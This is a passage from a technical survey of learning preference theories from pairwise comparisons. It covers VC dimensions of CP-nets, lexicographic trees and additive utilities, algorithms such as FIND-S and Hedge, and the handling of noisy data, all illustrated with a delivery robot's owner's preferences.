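The bound also depends on how many theories can be written, so adding a redundant rule to a theory makes it count twice. Counting preference graphs instead removes these duplicates. Each of the 523,776 unordered pairs is ranked one way, the other way or open, so there are at most 3^523,776 graphs. This lowers the bound by a factor of about 4,000, to about 5.8 million pairs, which is still more than the number of pairs that exist.

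Even the modest figure of 250 needs careful interpretation, because the bound limits only the distribution error. If D is uniform and the owner's only rule is f1 ≻ ¬f1, the empty theory meets the target without any data, as in the earlier twenty-feature example. The guarantee is more informative if most pairs drawn from D have a winner.

### The VC dimension

A hypothesis space shatters a set of pairs if, for every way of labelling those pairs, some theory in the space gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set that the space shatters. It depends only on the labels that theories give, so adding theories that give the same labels as existing ones doesn't change it.

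For example, eight theories state one unconditional preference about each of the robot's three features. The space of these eight theories shatters three swaps, one for each feature: 111 against 011, 111 against 101, and 111 against 110. There are eight ways to answer, and each matches one of the theories. The space cannot shatter four swaps, because at least two would change the same feature, and each theory favours the same value of that feature in both. The dimension on swaps is therefore 3.

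Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, explain the VC dimension in terms of whether to trust a theorist who designs her own questionnaire. She can pick questions that her theory would survive whatever the answers were, and the VC dimension is the length of the longest such questionnaire. Fitting three well-chosen swaps with one of the eight theories above therefore doesn't test the learner, because one of the eight would fit any answers.

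The number of pairs a learner needs grows in proportion to

(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A constant multiple of that many pairs is enough, and in the worst case no learner can succeed with far fewer. For a finite space, the dimension is at most log₂|H|, because shattering d pairs requires 2^d different theories. The dimension of single-rule theories over ten features is therefore at most 31.

For comparison, the total orders on M worlds have dimension M − 1. To show that the dimension is at least M − 1, write the worlds in a row and ask which world is preferred in each pair of neighbours, which makes M − 1 questions. If each answer is drawn as an arrow to the preferred world, the arrows run along a line and cannot form a cycle, so some total order agrees with the answers, whatever they are. To show that the dimension is at most M − 1, take any M different pairs and draw each as a line between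 its two worlds. A drawing with as many lines as points always contains a closed loop, and if the answers make the arrows all point the same way round that loop, no order can agree with them.

The robot's eight worlds therefore give a dimension of 7, and ten features give 1,023. Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues use the loop argument in *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations* to show that every class of transitive, irreflexive relations over N binary features has a dimension below 2^N. (A relation is irreflexive if it ranks nothing above itself.) There is no such limit with infinitely many alternatives because, as Basu and Echenique point out, one can then ask any number of questions that share no alternative, and some order will fit every set of answers.

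The upper bound of 2^N holds only if each answer identifies the preferred world. A preference theory can leave a pair unranked, so answering "no" to "is the first world preferred?" could mean either that the second is preferred or that neither is. There are 16 ordered pairs that put one of the robot's four injury-free worlds first and one of the other four second. No world that comes second in one of these pairs comes first in another, so any subset of the pairs is a consistent theory by itself. The theories therefore shatter all 16 pairs, far more than 7.

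No larger set of pairs allows every labelling. If three pairs in the set connected the same three worlds, either their arrows would form a cycle or one would follow from the other two, so at least one labelling would be impossible. Mantel's theorem says that a graph on M points with more than M²/4 lines must contain such a triangle. The dimension of unrestricted consistent theories is therefore M²/4 = 4^(N−1), or 262,144 for ten features. Sachdev was thus right that unrestricted theories need exponentially many examples in the worst case, although his bound does not prove it. Most of these examples are needed to recognise open pairs.

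### Shorter ceteris paribus rules

Sachdev addresses this by keeping the rule language but allowing only two kinds of rule. The first specifies which value of a feature is desirable, such as f1 ≻ ¬f1. The second prioritizes one feature over another, such as f1 ≻ f2, which ranks a safe, late delivery above a punctual one with an injury if the state of the parcel is the same. Either kind may have a condition of at most k features.

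Without conditions, ten features give 20 rules of the first kind and 180 of the second. Any subset of these 200 rules is a candidate theory, and the bound requires about 1,400 pairs. Allowing conditions of one feature raises this to about 24,000 pairs, and allowing conditions of two features raises it to about 184,000. Sachdev's count for rules with conditions of any length is too low because he adds the possibilities for each rule instead of multiplying them. For a fixed k, the number of pairs required grows as a power of N instead of exponentially.

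The drawback is that the robot's owner can no longer write f1 ≻ f2∧f3. Separate rules preferring safety to punctuality and safety to an intact parcel rank 100 above both 010 and 001, but do not determine how 100 compares with 011. An owner who considers one injury worse than both delivery failures together needs f1 ≻ f2∧f3.

*Logical Conditional Preference Theories* (2015) describes another way to extend the rules. A comparative preference statement has the form p > q || T, where T lists the features that must stay equal. With T = {f2, f3}, the statement that nobody being hurt is better than somebody being hurt has its usual four arrows. It has eight if only f3 must stay equal, and 16, including 100 → 011, if T is empty. With T empty, this one short statement puts safety before everything else. A learner that can also choose T has more theories to tell apart.

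### CP-nets

A CP-net gives each feature a set of parents and a table. Each table entry gives the value of the feature that the owner prefers, all else being equal, for one combination of the parents' values. An entry amounts to a conditional rule such as ¬f1 → (¬f2 ≻ f2), so a CP-net is a preference theory in which each rule concerns the value of one feature. A net is complete if no table has gaps, and acyclic if no feature is its own ancestor. Acyclic nets are always consistent.

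In a separable net, no feature has a parent, so the owner can state the robot's three goals but no exceptions to them. In a tree-shaped net, each feature has at most one parent. Making f1 the parent of f2 lets the owner say that the robot should be on time if nobody is hurt and late if somebody is. This net also settles a trade-off that the owner never stated. It contains 101 → 001, because safety is better, and 001 → 011, because the robot should be late after an accident, so 101 beats 011. It does not rank 100 against 011. To put 100 first, a CP-net would need a chain with a step where an intact parcel is worse than a broken one.

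Some preferences need more than one parent. In *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, Koriche and Zanuttini (2010) imagine a household robot that picks its owner's evening clothes. She prefers a red shirt if her jacket and trousers are the same colour and a white one if they differ. The robot needs to know both colours to choose the shirt, so the shirt has two parents.

Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, calculate the VC dimension of complete acyclic CP-nets on swaps. For binary features it is 2^N − 1 if there is no limit on parents. With at most k parents per feature, it is at least

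(N − k)2^k + 2^k − 1

This is the number of table entries in the largest such net. In an acyclic net, some feature has no parents and so has one entry. The next can have one parent and two entries, the next two parents and four entries, and so on up to the limit of k parents. The first k features have 2^k − 1 entries between them, and each of the other N − k features has 2^k. Each entry can be set either way, and a single swap tests it, so the nets shatter a set of swaps, one for each entry. For ten features, the formula gives 10, 19, 35 and 63 for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

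The figure for k = 0 is exact. For k between 1 and N − 2, Alanazi and colleagues prove only a lower bound, because the freedom to choose which features are parents may let the nets shatter larger sets. They also show that an earlier lower bound by Koriche and Zanuttini is wrong unless k is much smaller than N.

The figures stay the same if acyclic nets may have gaps in their tables. Alanazi and colleagues extend the value 2^N − 1 to all consistent nets, including cyclic ones. This holds for complete nets but fails when tables may have gaps. A counterexample with two features uses the ordered swaps (11, 10), (11, 01), (00, 10) and (00, 01). Each swap goes from 11 or 00 to 10 or 01, so no two can be chained. A net in which each feature is the other's parent can therefore express any subset of these swaps and leave the rest open. This makes the dimension 4, while the formula gives 3.

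All of these results are for swaps. Swaps are enough to determine a CP-net completely, but Alanazi and colleagues caution that their results do not cover comparisons of arbitrary pairs, which they think are likely in many real applications.

### Lexicographic orders and trees

In a lexicographic order, the most important feature on which two worlds differ decides between them. If the robot's owner puts safety first, punctuality second and an intact parcel third, the result is the total order from the previous section, from 111 down to 000. This puts 100 above 011 without a special rule. But the owner must have an answer for every pair, and no number of lesser goals can outweigh a greater one.

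Booth and colleagues, citing earlier work by Schmitt and Martignon, report that these orders have a VC dimension of exactly N. There are 10! × 2^10, or about 3.7 billion, ways to order ten features and choose the better value of each. That is slightly more than the number of single rules, so the counting bound again comes to about 250 pairs.

A lexicographic tree lets the order of importance, or the better value of a feature, depend on more important features. The robot's tree would start with safety. If nobody is hurt, punctuality comes next, and on time is better. If someone is hurt, the intact parcel could come next, then punctuality, with late better than on time. Booth and colleagues show that trees with conditional preferences have dimension 2^N − 1, even if the order of importance is the same on every branch. A full tree has that many nodes, and each can be tested with a separate example.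 They do not think this makes the trees useless, because decision trees have a dimension of similar size and have been learned with great success. The dimension describes the worst case, and a real owner may have only one or two exceptions.

Sometimes the designer already knows which value of each feature is better and only has to learn how much each feature matters. Zhu and Truszczynski study this case in *Learning Importance of Preferences* (2016) and allow several features to share a rank. At the first rank where two worlds differ, one is preferred if it is better on at least one feature of that rank and worse on none. If each world is better on some feature of that rank, the pair is left undecided. Putting safety at rank 1 and both delivery features at rank 2 reproduces the robot's four-rule theory, including the two pairs it leaves undecided. With ties allowed, there are about 102 million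 ways to rank ten features, which gives a counting bound of 215 pairs.

### Additive utilities

An additive utility gives each feature a weight and scores a world by adding the weights of the features it has. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 for safety, punctuality and an intact parcel, the scores reproduce the lexicographic order. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, a delivery that is safe but late and damaged (4) beats one that injures someone and is only punctual (3) or only intact (2), but loses to one that injures someone and is otherwise flawless (5). No lexicographic order can produce this ranking, and most owners would not want injuries traded off this way, though it is an ordinary way to weigh price against colour.

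Additive utilities can reproduce any lexicographic order by doubling the weight from each feature to the next more important one, so their dimension is at least N. A result by Basu and Echenique on preferences between vectors of numbers shows that it is at most N + 1. For ten features the dimension is therefore 10 or 11, even though the weights can take infinitely many values and the counting bound does not apply. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) also takes the number of features as the dimension of this class. Its definition of learning allows for noisy answers, where a random amount is added to the difference between two scores before the person answers.

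Additive utilities are limited because a feature's weight never changes. If being on time adds 3 when nobody is hurt, it also adds 3 when somebody is, so the owner cannot ask the robot to stop and help. An extra weight for a combination of features solves this. If being on time (f1) has weight −2 and being on time with nobody hurt (f1∧f2) has weight 5, then being on time adds 3 when nobody is hurt and subtracts 2 when somebody is.

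*Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) analyses scores with N^k such weights and gives their comparisons a dimension of N^k. With ten features taken in pairs, the dimension is 100, or about 55 if each feature and each pair gets only one weight. The neural networks that AI developers use as scoring functions have far more weights.

### Preferences over uncertain outcomes

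So far, the owner has compared outcomes that are certain. Basu and Echenique study choices between plans whose payoff depends on an unknown state of the world. For example, a robot must pick a route without knowing whether the corridor is empty, busy or blocked. They compare three standard theories of how people choose.

In expected utility theory, the owner gives each state a probability and picks the plan with the higher average payoff. The theory's VC dimension equals the number of states. In Choquet expected utility, the owner gives weights to sets of states, and these weights need not add up like probabilities, so the theory can describe people who dislike unknown odds. Its VC dimension grows exponentially with the number of states. It is between 252 and 1,025 for ten states and at least 184,756 for twenty.

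In max-min expected utility, the owner considers a whole set of probability distributions and judges each plan by the worst of them. The dimension is 2 with two states and infinite with three or more. With two states, a probability distribution is a point on a line, and a set of them is an interval described by its two ends. With three states, the distributions fill a triangle, and the set can be any convex shape inside it. Comparing a plan with a fixed payment means checking whether the shape lies entirely on one side of a line. Any number of lines can be drawn across a disc so that each cuts off a separate sliver at its edge. For every pattern of answers, removing the right slivers leaves a convex shape that matches, so some max-min owner would have given those answers. No amount of data can therefore guarantee accurate predictions for every distribution of questions.

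These results assume that each additional unit of payoff is worth the same to the owner. If the learner also had to find out how much the owner values money, all three dimensions would rise. The infinite dimension becomes finite if the designer limits the number of corners the shape may have. The case for max-min theory therefore depends on such restrictions. Counting parameters is not a substitute for them, because some models with a single parameter have an infinite dimension.

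### When the owner falls outside the language

The guarantees above assume that the hypothesis space contains the true theory. Suppose the robot's owner wants it to be late after an accident, but the learner may return only separable nets. Whichever value of f2 the learner picks, it gets two of the 12 swaps wrong, so its error on swaps stays at 17% or more however many answers it gets. A tree-shaped net could reach zero error, but its dimension is at least 5, compared with 3 for the separable net, so the separable learner may still make fewer mistakes when there are very few answers.

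Learners that give each item a single score have a similar problem. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* warns that such a model may not fit comparisons in which someone produced the better answer by editing the worse one. A richer language also takes more computation to use. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, Fargier and Mengin (2021) propose a family of languages with an adjustable parameter that balances how much they can express against how hard it is to answer some questions about them.

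A sensible designer would start with a small language and check it on held-out pairs. If the errors cluster around particular circumstances, such as accidents, and stop falling as more answers arrive, the language probably can't express an exception that the owner makes. If the errors are still falling, more comparisons will help more than a richer language.

The table compares the languages for ten features. The CP-net figures are for swaps and the others for arbitrary pairs.

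| Language | Example of what it can express | What it cannot express | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any consistent set of rules | A safe failure beats a flawless delivery with an injury | No consistent ranking is out of reach | 262,144 (1,023 if every pair has a winner) |
| A single rule | The same preference on its own | Separate goals side by side | At most 31 |
| Separable CP-net | Safe, on time and intact are each better | Exceptions | 10 |
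| CP-net, at most 1 parent | Be late if somebody is hurt | A preference that depends on two features | At least 19 |
| CP-net, at most 2 parents | Red shirt if jacket and trousers match | A preference that depends on three features | At least 35 |
| CP-net, at most 3 parents | A shirt colour that also depends on the shoes | A preference that depends on four features | At least 63 |
| Acyclic CP-net, no limit | Exceptions that depend on any number of features | Two features that each depend on the other | 1,023 |
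| Lexicographic order | Safety first, then punctuality, then the parcel | Lesser goals that together outweigh a greater one | 10 |
| Lexicographic tree with conditional preferences | The same order, but late is better after an accident | Lesser goals that together outweigh a greater one | 1,023 |
| Additive utility | Two lesser goals together outweigh a greater one | Exceptions | 10 or 11 |
| Additive utility with weights for pairs | On time is good only if nobody is hurt | Some exceptions that depend on two or more features | About 55 |

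## Finding a theory that fits the comparisons at hand

Once the designer has chosen a hypothesis space, the learner must find a theory in it that agrees with the ranked pairs. A learner that has every arrow of the preference graph can compress the arrows into rules mechanically, but there are usually far too many arrows for this. With only a sample, the learner must also work out which unseen pairs the rules cover. If the owner has several rules, finding a theory that fits can take an impractical amount of computation even when every answer is correct.

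### Merging the arrows of a complete graph

Sachdev's first algorithm takes the whole preference graph and returns rules with wildcards, a notation from McGeachie's thesis. In the rule 1∗0 ≻ 0∗0, the asterisk stands for either value of f2, which must be the same on both sides. The rule therefore represents two arrows in the graph, 110 → 010 and 100 → 000.

The algorithm first groups the arrows by which features flip and in which direction. Within each group, it looks for arrows that differ only in the value of one other feature and merges them by putting a wildcard there. For example, take these four arrows:

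1. 100 → 000
2. 101 → 001
3. 110 → 010
4. 111 → 011

All four arrows flip f1 from 1 to 0 and leave f2 and f3 unchanged, so they form one group. Arrows 1 and 3 differ only in f2, and so do arrows 2 and 4. Merging each pair gives 1∗0 ≻ 0∗0 and 1∗1 ≻ 0∗1. (The thesis misprints these with the same string on both sides.) The two new rules differ only in f3, so merging them gives 1∗∗ ≻ 0∗∗, which is the rule f1 ≻ ¬f1.

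If arrow 4 were missing, this last step would be wrong. To prevent such errors, the algorithm labels each rule with the numbers of the arrows merged into it, and adds a wildcard at a feature only if every arrow on the label has a partner there. Without arrow 4, arrow 3 would have no partner at f3, so the algorithm would keep 1∗0 ≻ 0∗0 and add a second rule, 10∗ ≻ 00∗, to cover arrow 2.

Sachdev claims that the output always reproduces the input graph exactly, but the procedure as printed can add false arrows because a label may omit arrows that its rule covers. For example, the label of 10∗ ≻ 00∗ lists only arrow 2, because arrow 1 already belongs to another rule.

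Four features are enough for this to cause an error. Suppose an owner prefers f4 to ¬f4 except when f1, f2 and f3 all have the same value, which gives six arrows. Merging at f1 leaves the arrows 0111 → 0110 and 1001 → 1000 unmerged. At f2, the first of them becomes 0∗11 ≻ 0∗10, but its label still lists one arrow. At f3 it becomes 0∗∗1 ≻ 0∗∗0, which wrongly includes 0001 → 0000. The other arrow becomes 1∗∗1 ≻ 1∗∗0 in the same way, and together the two rules amount to an unconditional preference for f4. Changing the order of the features does not help, because f1, f2 and f3 are interchangeable here. Listing every covered arrow on the label fixes the problem.

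Sachdev gives the running time as O(N|E|²), where N is the number of features and |E| is the number of arrows. For a single goal over twenty features, N|E|² is about 5.5 trillion. A program can avoid much of that work by storing the arrows in a lookup table, which lets it find all the partners with about ten million look-ups. The more serious obstacle is the number of arrows, which grows exponentially with the number of features even for a single goal.

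The output can also be much longer than the theory that produced the graph, partly because the graph contains every arrow implied by transitivity and the algorithm treats each one as if it came directly from a rule. Given the 19 arrows of the robot owner's three goals, it returns seven rules: the three goals, three rules such as 11∗ ≻ 00∗ in which two goals change together, and 111 ≻ 000. The last four are redundant. Ten goals would give 1,023 rules. Sachdev suggests removing redundant rules afterwards but gives no method.

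The other cause is overlap, which Sachdev shows with four arrows over five features. All of them flip f3 from 1 to 0:

- A: 00111 → 00011
- B: 01111 → 01011
- C: 11111 → 11011
- D: 11101 → 11001

A and B match at f2, B and C at f1, and C and D at f4. If the algorithm starts with f1, it merges B and C into ∗1111 ≻ ∗1011. It then needs 0∗111 ≻ 0∗011 to cover A, and 111∗1 ≻ 110∗1 to cover D. These two rules also cover B and C, so the first rule is redundant.

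Sachdev leaves a feature until last if the arrows that match at it also match at other features that differ from arrow to arrow. Leaving f1 until last here prevents the redundant rule. The result may still not be minimal. With complete labels, the six-arrow example gives four rules, none redundant, although three would be enough. Engineers simplify logic circuits in a similar way with the Quine–McCluskey method, which first finds all the widest possible rules and then selects a smallest set that covers everything.

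The algorithm also cannot reassemble a rule whose arrows flip different features. The three arrows of f1 ≻ f2∧f3 fall into three separate groups, so the algorithm outputs three rules. Sachdev says the single rule would be the ideal output but leaves open how to find it.

### One rule and a sample of its arrows

For an owner whose theory is a single rule, Sachdev adapts FIND-S, a procedure from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*. FIND-S starts with a rule whose two sides each contain every feature and its negation, so no world can satisfy either side. For each ranked pair, it deletes from the left side everything false in the preferred world, and from the right side everything false in the other world. The work per pair is proportional to N.

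Suppose the owner's rule is f1 ≻ f2∧f3 and the learner sees all three of its arrows.

| Ranked pair | Left side afterwards | Right side afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ≻ 011 | f1∧¬f2∧¬f3 | ¬f1∧f2∧f3 |
| 101 ≻ 011 | f1∧¬f2 | ¬f1∧f2∧f3 |
| 110 ≻ 011 | f1 | ¬f1∧f2∧f3 |

FIND-S returns f1 ≻ ¬f1∧f2∧f3. This rule reproduces the three training pairs, but it also ranks 111 above 011, a pair the owner's rule leaves unranked. The training error is 0 and the graph error is 1/3. No further ranked pair can reveal the mistake, because the training set already contains every arrow in the owner's graph.

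The extra arrow comes from the two "and not" conditions in the definition of a rule. The preferred worlds have f1 but not both f2 and f3. No conjunction of single features expresses this, so FIND-S keeps only f1 on the left side. The only less preferred world is 011, so FIND-S adds ¬f1 to the right side. Under the owner's rule, 111 satisfies both sides, so it belongs to neither group. Under the learned rule, 111 satisfies only the left side, so it counts as a preferred world.

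Not every rule causes this problem. For example, FIND-S recovers f1∧f2 ≻ f3∧f4 exactly from its nine arrows. The mistake occurs when, apart from any shared conditions, one side has a single feature and the other has several that do not contradict it. If the longer side has j features, the graph error after FIND-S has processed all the arrows is 1/(2^j − 1), which is at most 1/3. The robot's owner would probably agree with the extra ranking, which places a flawless delivery without an injury above one with an injury. But somebody who prefers tea to coffee with cake does not necessarily want tea added to the coffee and cake.

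This undermines Sachdev's argument that single-rule theories are PAC-learnable by this procedure. PAC learning requires low error for every distribution of examples. If the distribution contains only true arrows, extra rankings never count as errors, and the claim holds in that limited sense. But if half of the examples are the pair (111, 011), marked "not preferred", and the other half are the three true arrows, FIND-S is wrong half the time, however many examples it receives. It does not use examples marked "not preferred", so it still learns the same rule.

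The bound of about 250 pairs for ten features applies to a learner that classifies all its examples correctly, including those marked "not preferred". Such a learner could find the correct rule because it is in the hypothesis space. Single-rule theories may therefore still be PAC-learnable, but proving this would require an efficient procedure that uses both kinds of example, and the thesis does not provide one.

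FIND-S also fails when the data come from more than one rule. Suppose the owner has the goals f1 and f2, and the learner sees 100 ≻ 000 and 010 ≻ 000. The preferred worlds have only ¬f3 in common, so FIND-S returns ¬f3 ≻ ¬f1∧¬f2∧¬f3. Every world that satisfies the right side of this rule also satisfies the left, so the rule yields no arrows and reproduces neither example.

### Why several rules are hard to fit

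A learner can always memorise comparisons that contain no cycle, so the difficulty is fitting them with a theory in a language narrow enough for the theory to generalise to new pairs. Much of the research on this problem uses CP-nets.

A single comparison can support several different CP-nets. Suppose the robot's owner says that 101 is better than 011, so a safe, late delivery beats a punctual one with an injury. A CP-net can only produce this ranking through a chain of swaps, and there are two shortest chains:

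- 101 → 001 → 011 requires that safety is better when the robot is late, and that being late is better when somebody is hurt.
- 101 → 111 → 011 requires that being late is better when nobody is hurt, and that safety is better when the robot is on time.

The learner has to choose a chain of flips to explain each comparison, and each choice affects how it can explain the others. If the two worlds in a comparison differ in five features, there are 120 orders in which to flip them, as well as longer chains that flip a feature and later flip it back. The chosen chains must all fit into one set of tables without giving any feature too many parents.

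Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou (2009), in *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees*, proved that this learning problem is intractable even under several simplifying assumptions. According to Alanazi and colleagues, deciding whether a CP-net agrees with a set of comparisons is NP-hard even if the net is acyclic, each feature has at most two parents (or any higher fixed limit), and the worlds in each comparison differ in at most two features. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

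Dimopoulos and colleagues used this result to show that acyclic CP-nets with a limited number of parents are not efficiently PAC-learnable from arbitrary comparisons. The obstacle is computation. A modest sample may contain enough information to identify a good net, but no known algorithm can reliably find that net in a reasonable time. This is a worst-case result, so a particular owner's comparisons may still be easy to fit.

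The problem may still be hard even when no variable has parents. In *The Complexity of Learning Separable Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, Lang and Mengin (2009) consider three forms of compatibility between a separable net and a set of comparisons. The choice of definition matters a great deal, as comparing two possible definitions shows.

If the net must entail every comparison, the preferred world in each pair must have the better value of every feature on which the two worlds differ. A program can check this in one pass by noting which values each comparison requires and looking for conflicts. But this requirement allows no trade-offs. For example, 101 ≻ 011 would require being late to be better than being on time, so the learner could not also fit 110 ≻ 100.

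Finding a net can be harder under a more lenient definition of fit, which lets the net leave a comparison open as long as it doesn't reverse it. The preferred world then needs the better value of at least one feature on which the two worlds differ. For example, the comparison 101 ≻ 011 becomes the condition "safe is better than hurt, or late is better than on time". Finding a net that meets a list of such conditions is the satisfiability problem. This problem is easy if the worlds in each comparison differ in at most two features, but NP-complete if they may differ in three.

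### Learning from swaps

Dimopoulos and colleagues avoid the difficulty by restricting the data. They found an efficient algorithm for comparisons they call transparent, which include all swaps, and proved that it is a PAC learner when every example is transparent. Swaps are easier to use because there is no choice of chain. If 110 beats 010, the table for f1 must prefer 1 when f2 is 1 and f3 is 0.

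For swaps, a simple procedure finds an acyclic net if one exists:

1. Find every feature whose swaps all favour the same value. These features need no parents.
2. For each remaining feature, look for a small set of parents among the features already placed, such that swaps with the same parent values never disagree.
3. Repeat until every feature has a place.

Parents always come from the features already placed, so the net cannot contain a cycle. If a suitable net exists, the procedure can always place another feature, because the first unplaced feature in that net's order has all its parents in place. With ten features and at most two parents per feature, the procedure tries at most 46 sets of parents for each feature in each round.

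Suppose the robot's owner ranks five swaps: 110 ≻ 010, 101 ≻ 001, 111 ≻ 110, 110 ≻ 100 and 001 ≻ 011. The owner prefers safety in the first two and an intact parcel in the third, so f1 and f3 need no parents. The owner prefers punctuality in the fourth swap, where nobody is hurt and the parcel is broken, but lateness in the fifth, where somebody is hurt and the parcel is intact. Either f1 or f3 could be the parent that explains this difference. A sixth swap, 000 ≻ 010, rules out f3 as the only parent, because the parcel is broken, as in 110 ≻ 100, but the owner prefers lateness. The learner then makes f1 the parent and obtains the exception about stopping to help.

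The restriction to swaps is a serious limitation when the data was not designed to contain them. Suppose a shop sells 50 products, each described by ten independent features that are equally likely to be yes or no. On average, only about 12 of the 1,225 pairs of products would be swaps.

Learning from existing items raises a related problem, because they cover few of the possible worlds. Obiedkov, in *From Preferences over Objects to Preferences over Concepts*, asks what choosing a strawberry over an apple implies about a raspberry and a pear. He uses formal concept analysis, a mathematical method for grouping objects by the attributes they share, to derive preferences between sets of attributes, including ceteris paribus preferences. A strawberry and an apple differ in many ways, so the choice alone does not show whether colour, taste or size was responsible. If no two fruits differ only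 in colour, the data cannot directly test a ceteris paribus rule about colour. A learner that accepted every rule with no counterexample in the data would then accept both "red is better" and its opposite.

*An Empirical Investigation of Ceteris Paribus Learnability* (Michael and Papageorgiou, 2013) was the first experimental study of an algorithm that learns CP-nets reliably and efficiently with minimal intrusion on the user. Alanazi and colleagues report that it tested the algorithm of Dimopoulos and colleagues and introduced an efficient way to check whether a comparison is transparent. The check matters because the algorithm's guarantee holds only if every comparison it receives is transparent.

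Good data for testing such learners were scarce. In the conference tutorial *CP-nets*, Allen, Goldsmith and Rossi (2016) gave the lack of any database of CP-nets from human subjects as one reason to generate nets at random. In *Uniform Random Generation and Dominance Testing for CP-Nets*, Allen, Goldsmith and colleagues (2017) warned that researchers had usually generated their nets in an ad hoc way that might have introduced a large statistical bias into earlier experiments.

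The tutorial describes a simple method of generating nets that can introduce bias. It draws random links between features and then fills in each table entry at random. If a feature has one parent, its table has two entries, which agree half the time. When they agree, the parent has no effect, so an experiment meant to test nets with one parent is partly testing the easier case of no parents. Even a uniform sample of nets would not show how well a learner works for people, whose preferences are unlikely to be uniformly distributed.

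### Comparisons that contradict each other

People make mistakes and change their minds, and a data set may combine the answers of several people. Even one mistake can make the merging algorithm produce a much larger theory. Suppose an owner's only rule is f1 ≻ ¬f1 and there are twenty features. If one of the 524,288 arrows is reversed, the algorithm needs at least 19 wildcard rules to cover the correct arrows, because no rule can imply the original direction of the reversed arrow. It needs another rule for the reversed arrow, so the theory grows from one rule to at least 20.

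If the comparisons form a cycle, such as 100 ≻ 010, 010 ≻ 001 and 001 ≻ 100, a natural response is to look for the ranking that disagrees with as few of them as possible. In this cycle, three rankings tie, each disagreeing with one comparison. Asking the owner the same questions again might break the tie.

Cohen, Schapire and Singer (1999), in *Learning to Order Things*, studied a version of this problem in which the feedback may contain cycles. Their method first learns a preference function, which takes two items and returns a number from 0 to 1. A value near 1 is a strong recommendation to rank the first item higher, a value near 0 is a strong recommendation to rank the second higher, and 1/2 is an abstention. The method then looks for the total order that best agrees with this function.

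They proved that the second stage is NP-complete. Their proof starts from a known hard problem, ordering a set of items subject to conditions on many triples. For each triple a, b and c, they construct three simple rankings, which put a above b, b above c, and c above a, respectively. An order can agree with at most two of the three. Deciding whether one order can agree with two of the three rankings for every triple is equivalent to the original hard problem.

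Cohen and colleagues therefore use greedy algorithms that are guaranteed to find a good approximation. When most answers are reliable, a learner needs a guarantee that limits the number of disagreements. Agreeing with at least half of the comparisons is easy, since for any order, either it or its reverse will do so. If an owner made only 10 slips in 1,000 answers, the best order disagrees with at most 10 comparisons, but guaranteeing only half agreement would allow 500 disagreements.

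*An Efficient Reduction of Ranking to Classification* (2007) bounds the disagreement between the final ranking and the learned preference function, and compares the bound with the result of Cohen and colleagues. Its algorithm is practical for ranking more than several thousand items, and is faster still if only the top of the list matters. But twenty features give more than a million worlds, and a ranked list contains no general rules for the owner to inspect.

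The first stage comes closer to learning rules. Cohen and colleagues combine the advice of several "ranking experts", such as different search engines, and use an algorithm called Hedge to adjust each one's weight. After each round of feedback, the algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by β^loss, where β is between 0 and 1, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. An expert's loss is its average over the round's comparisons, counting 0 if it agrees with the feedback, 1 if it disagrees and 1/2 if it abstains.

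Each expert could also be a preference rule. Suppose the candidates are f1 ≻ ¬f1, ¬f1 ≻ f1 and f2 ≻ ¬f2, and each round has two comparisons that favour f1 and one mistaken comparison against it. The three rules then have losses of 1/3, 2/3 and 1/2 per round. If β is 1/2 and the weights start out equal, after ten rounds the correct rule has 71% of the weight, its opposite has 7%, and the irrelevant rule has 22%. The repeated mistakes slow the learner down but do not prevent it from finding the correct rule.

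However, Hedge's guarantee is weak for theories with several rules. It compares the total loss of the combined function with that of the best single expert, and a single rule abstains on most comparisons. If an owner has ten goals and the swaps are spread evenly among them, each correct rule agrees with one comparison in ten and abstains on the rest. Its average loss is 0.45, barely better than the 0.5 it would get by always abstaining. The guarantee is more useful when the experts are search engines, because each one ranks a large share of the pages.

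### Learning CP-nets from noisy data

Other researchers have adapted CP-net learners to noisy data. Alanazi and colleagues list three approaches: statistical hypothesis testing, evolutionary algorithms and other heuristic searches, and learning the preference graph directly. The last takes time exponential in the number of features, as the merging algorithm does.

With hypothesis testing, the learner records a preference only if the evidence for it is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose the learner has ten independent swaps about punctuality in cases where nobody is hurt, and eight of them favour being on time. If the owner answered at random, at least eight answers would favour being on time 5.5% of the time, so a learner with a 5% threshold would leave this table entry open. With nine out of ten, the figure falls to 1.1%, and the learner would fill it in. Even so, if the owner is indifferent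 on 100 table entries, about five will pass a 5% test by chance.

A heuristic search instead begins with some net and makes small changes, such as reversing a table entry or adding a parent, and usually keeps those that reduce the number of errors. An evolutionary algorithm does this with a population of nets and also combines parts of different nets. These methods can use comparisons that are not swaps, but they may stop at a net that no small change improves, even though a very different net would fit better. It is then unclear whether the remaining errors come from noise in the answers, a language that is too narrow, or a search that ended too early.

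Labernia and colleagues developed an online algorithm that updates its CP-net as each swap arrives, without needing to store the whole data set. They assume that a group of people has one overall set of preferences and that the noise comes from individuals who depart from it. Alanazi and colleagues report that Labernia and colleagues proved that the algorithm closely approximates the group's net and also tested it with random noise. Whether this is the right way to treat disagreement depends on how people will use the net. If one member of a household wants the robot to be punctual and another wants it to be careful, treating the minority view as noise produces a net that is wrong for whoever holds that view.

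Combining separate models of different people's preferences can produce inconsistent preferences, even when each model is consistent. Liu and Truszczynski (2016), in *Learning Partial Lexicographic Preference Trees and Forests over Multi-Valued Attributes*, found that lexicographic trees can accurately model preferences that arise in practice. They also studied forests, in which many trees vote on each pair and the majority decides. Suppose three trees rank the features by importance in the orders f1, f2, f3, then f2, f3, f1, and finally f3, f1, f2, with 1 always the better value. Two of the three trees put world 100 above 010, two put 010 above 001, and two put 001 above 100. Forests may predict individual comparisons well, but a robot could not use this one to choose the best of the three worlds.

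### Rules that trade length against errors

ILASP, a program developed by Mark Law, Alessandra Russo and Krysia Broda, learns logic programs from examples, which can include ranked pairs. It represents preferences as weak constraints, each with an unwanted condition, a weight and a priority level. The better of two worlds is the one with the lower total weight at the highest priority level where their totals differ.

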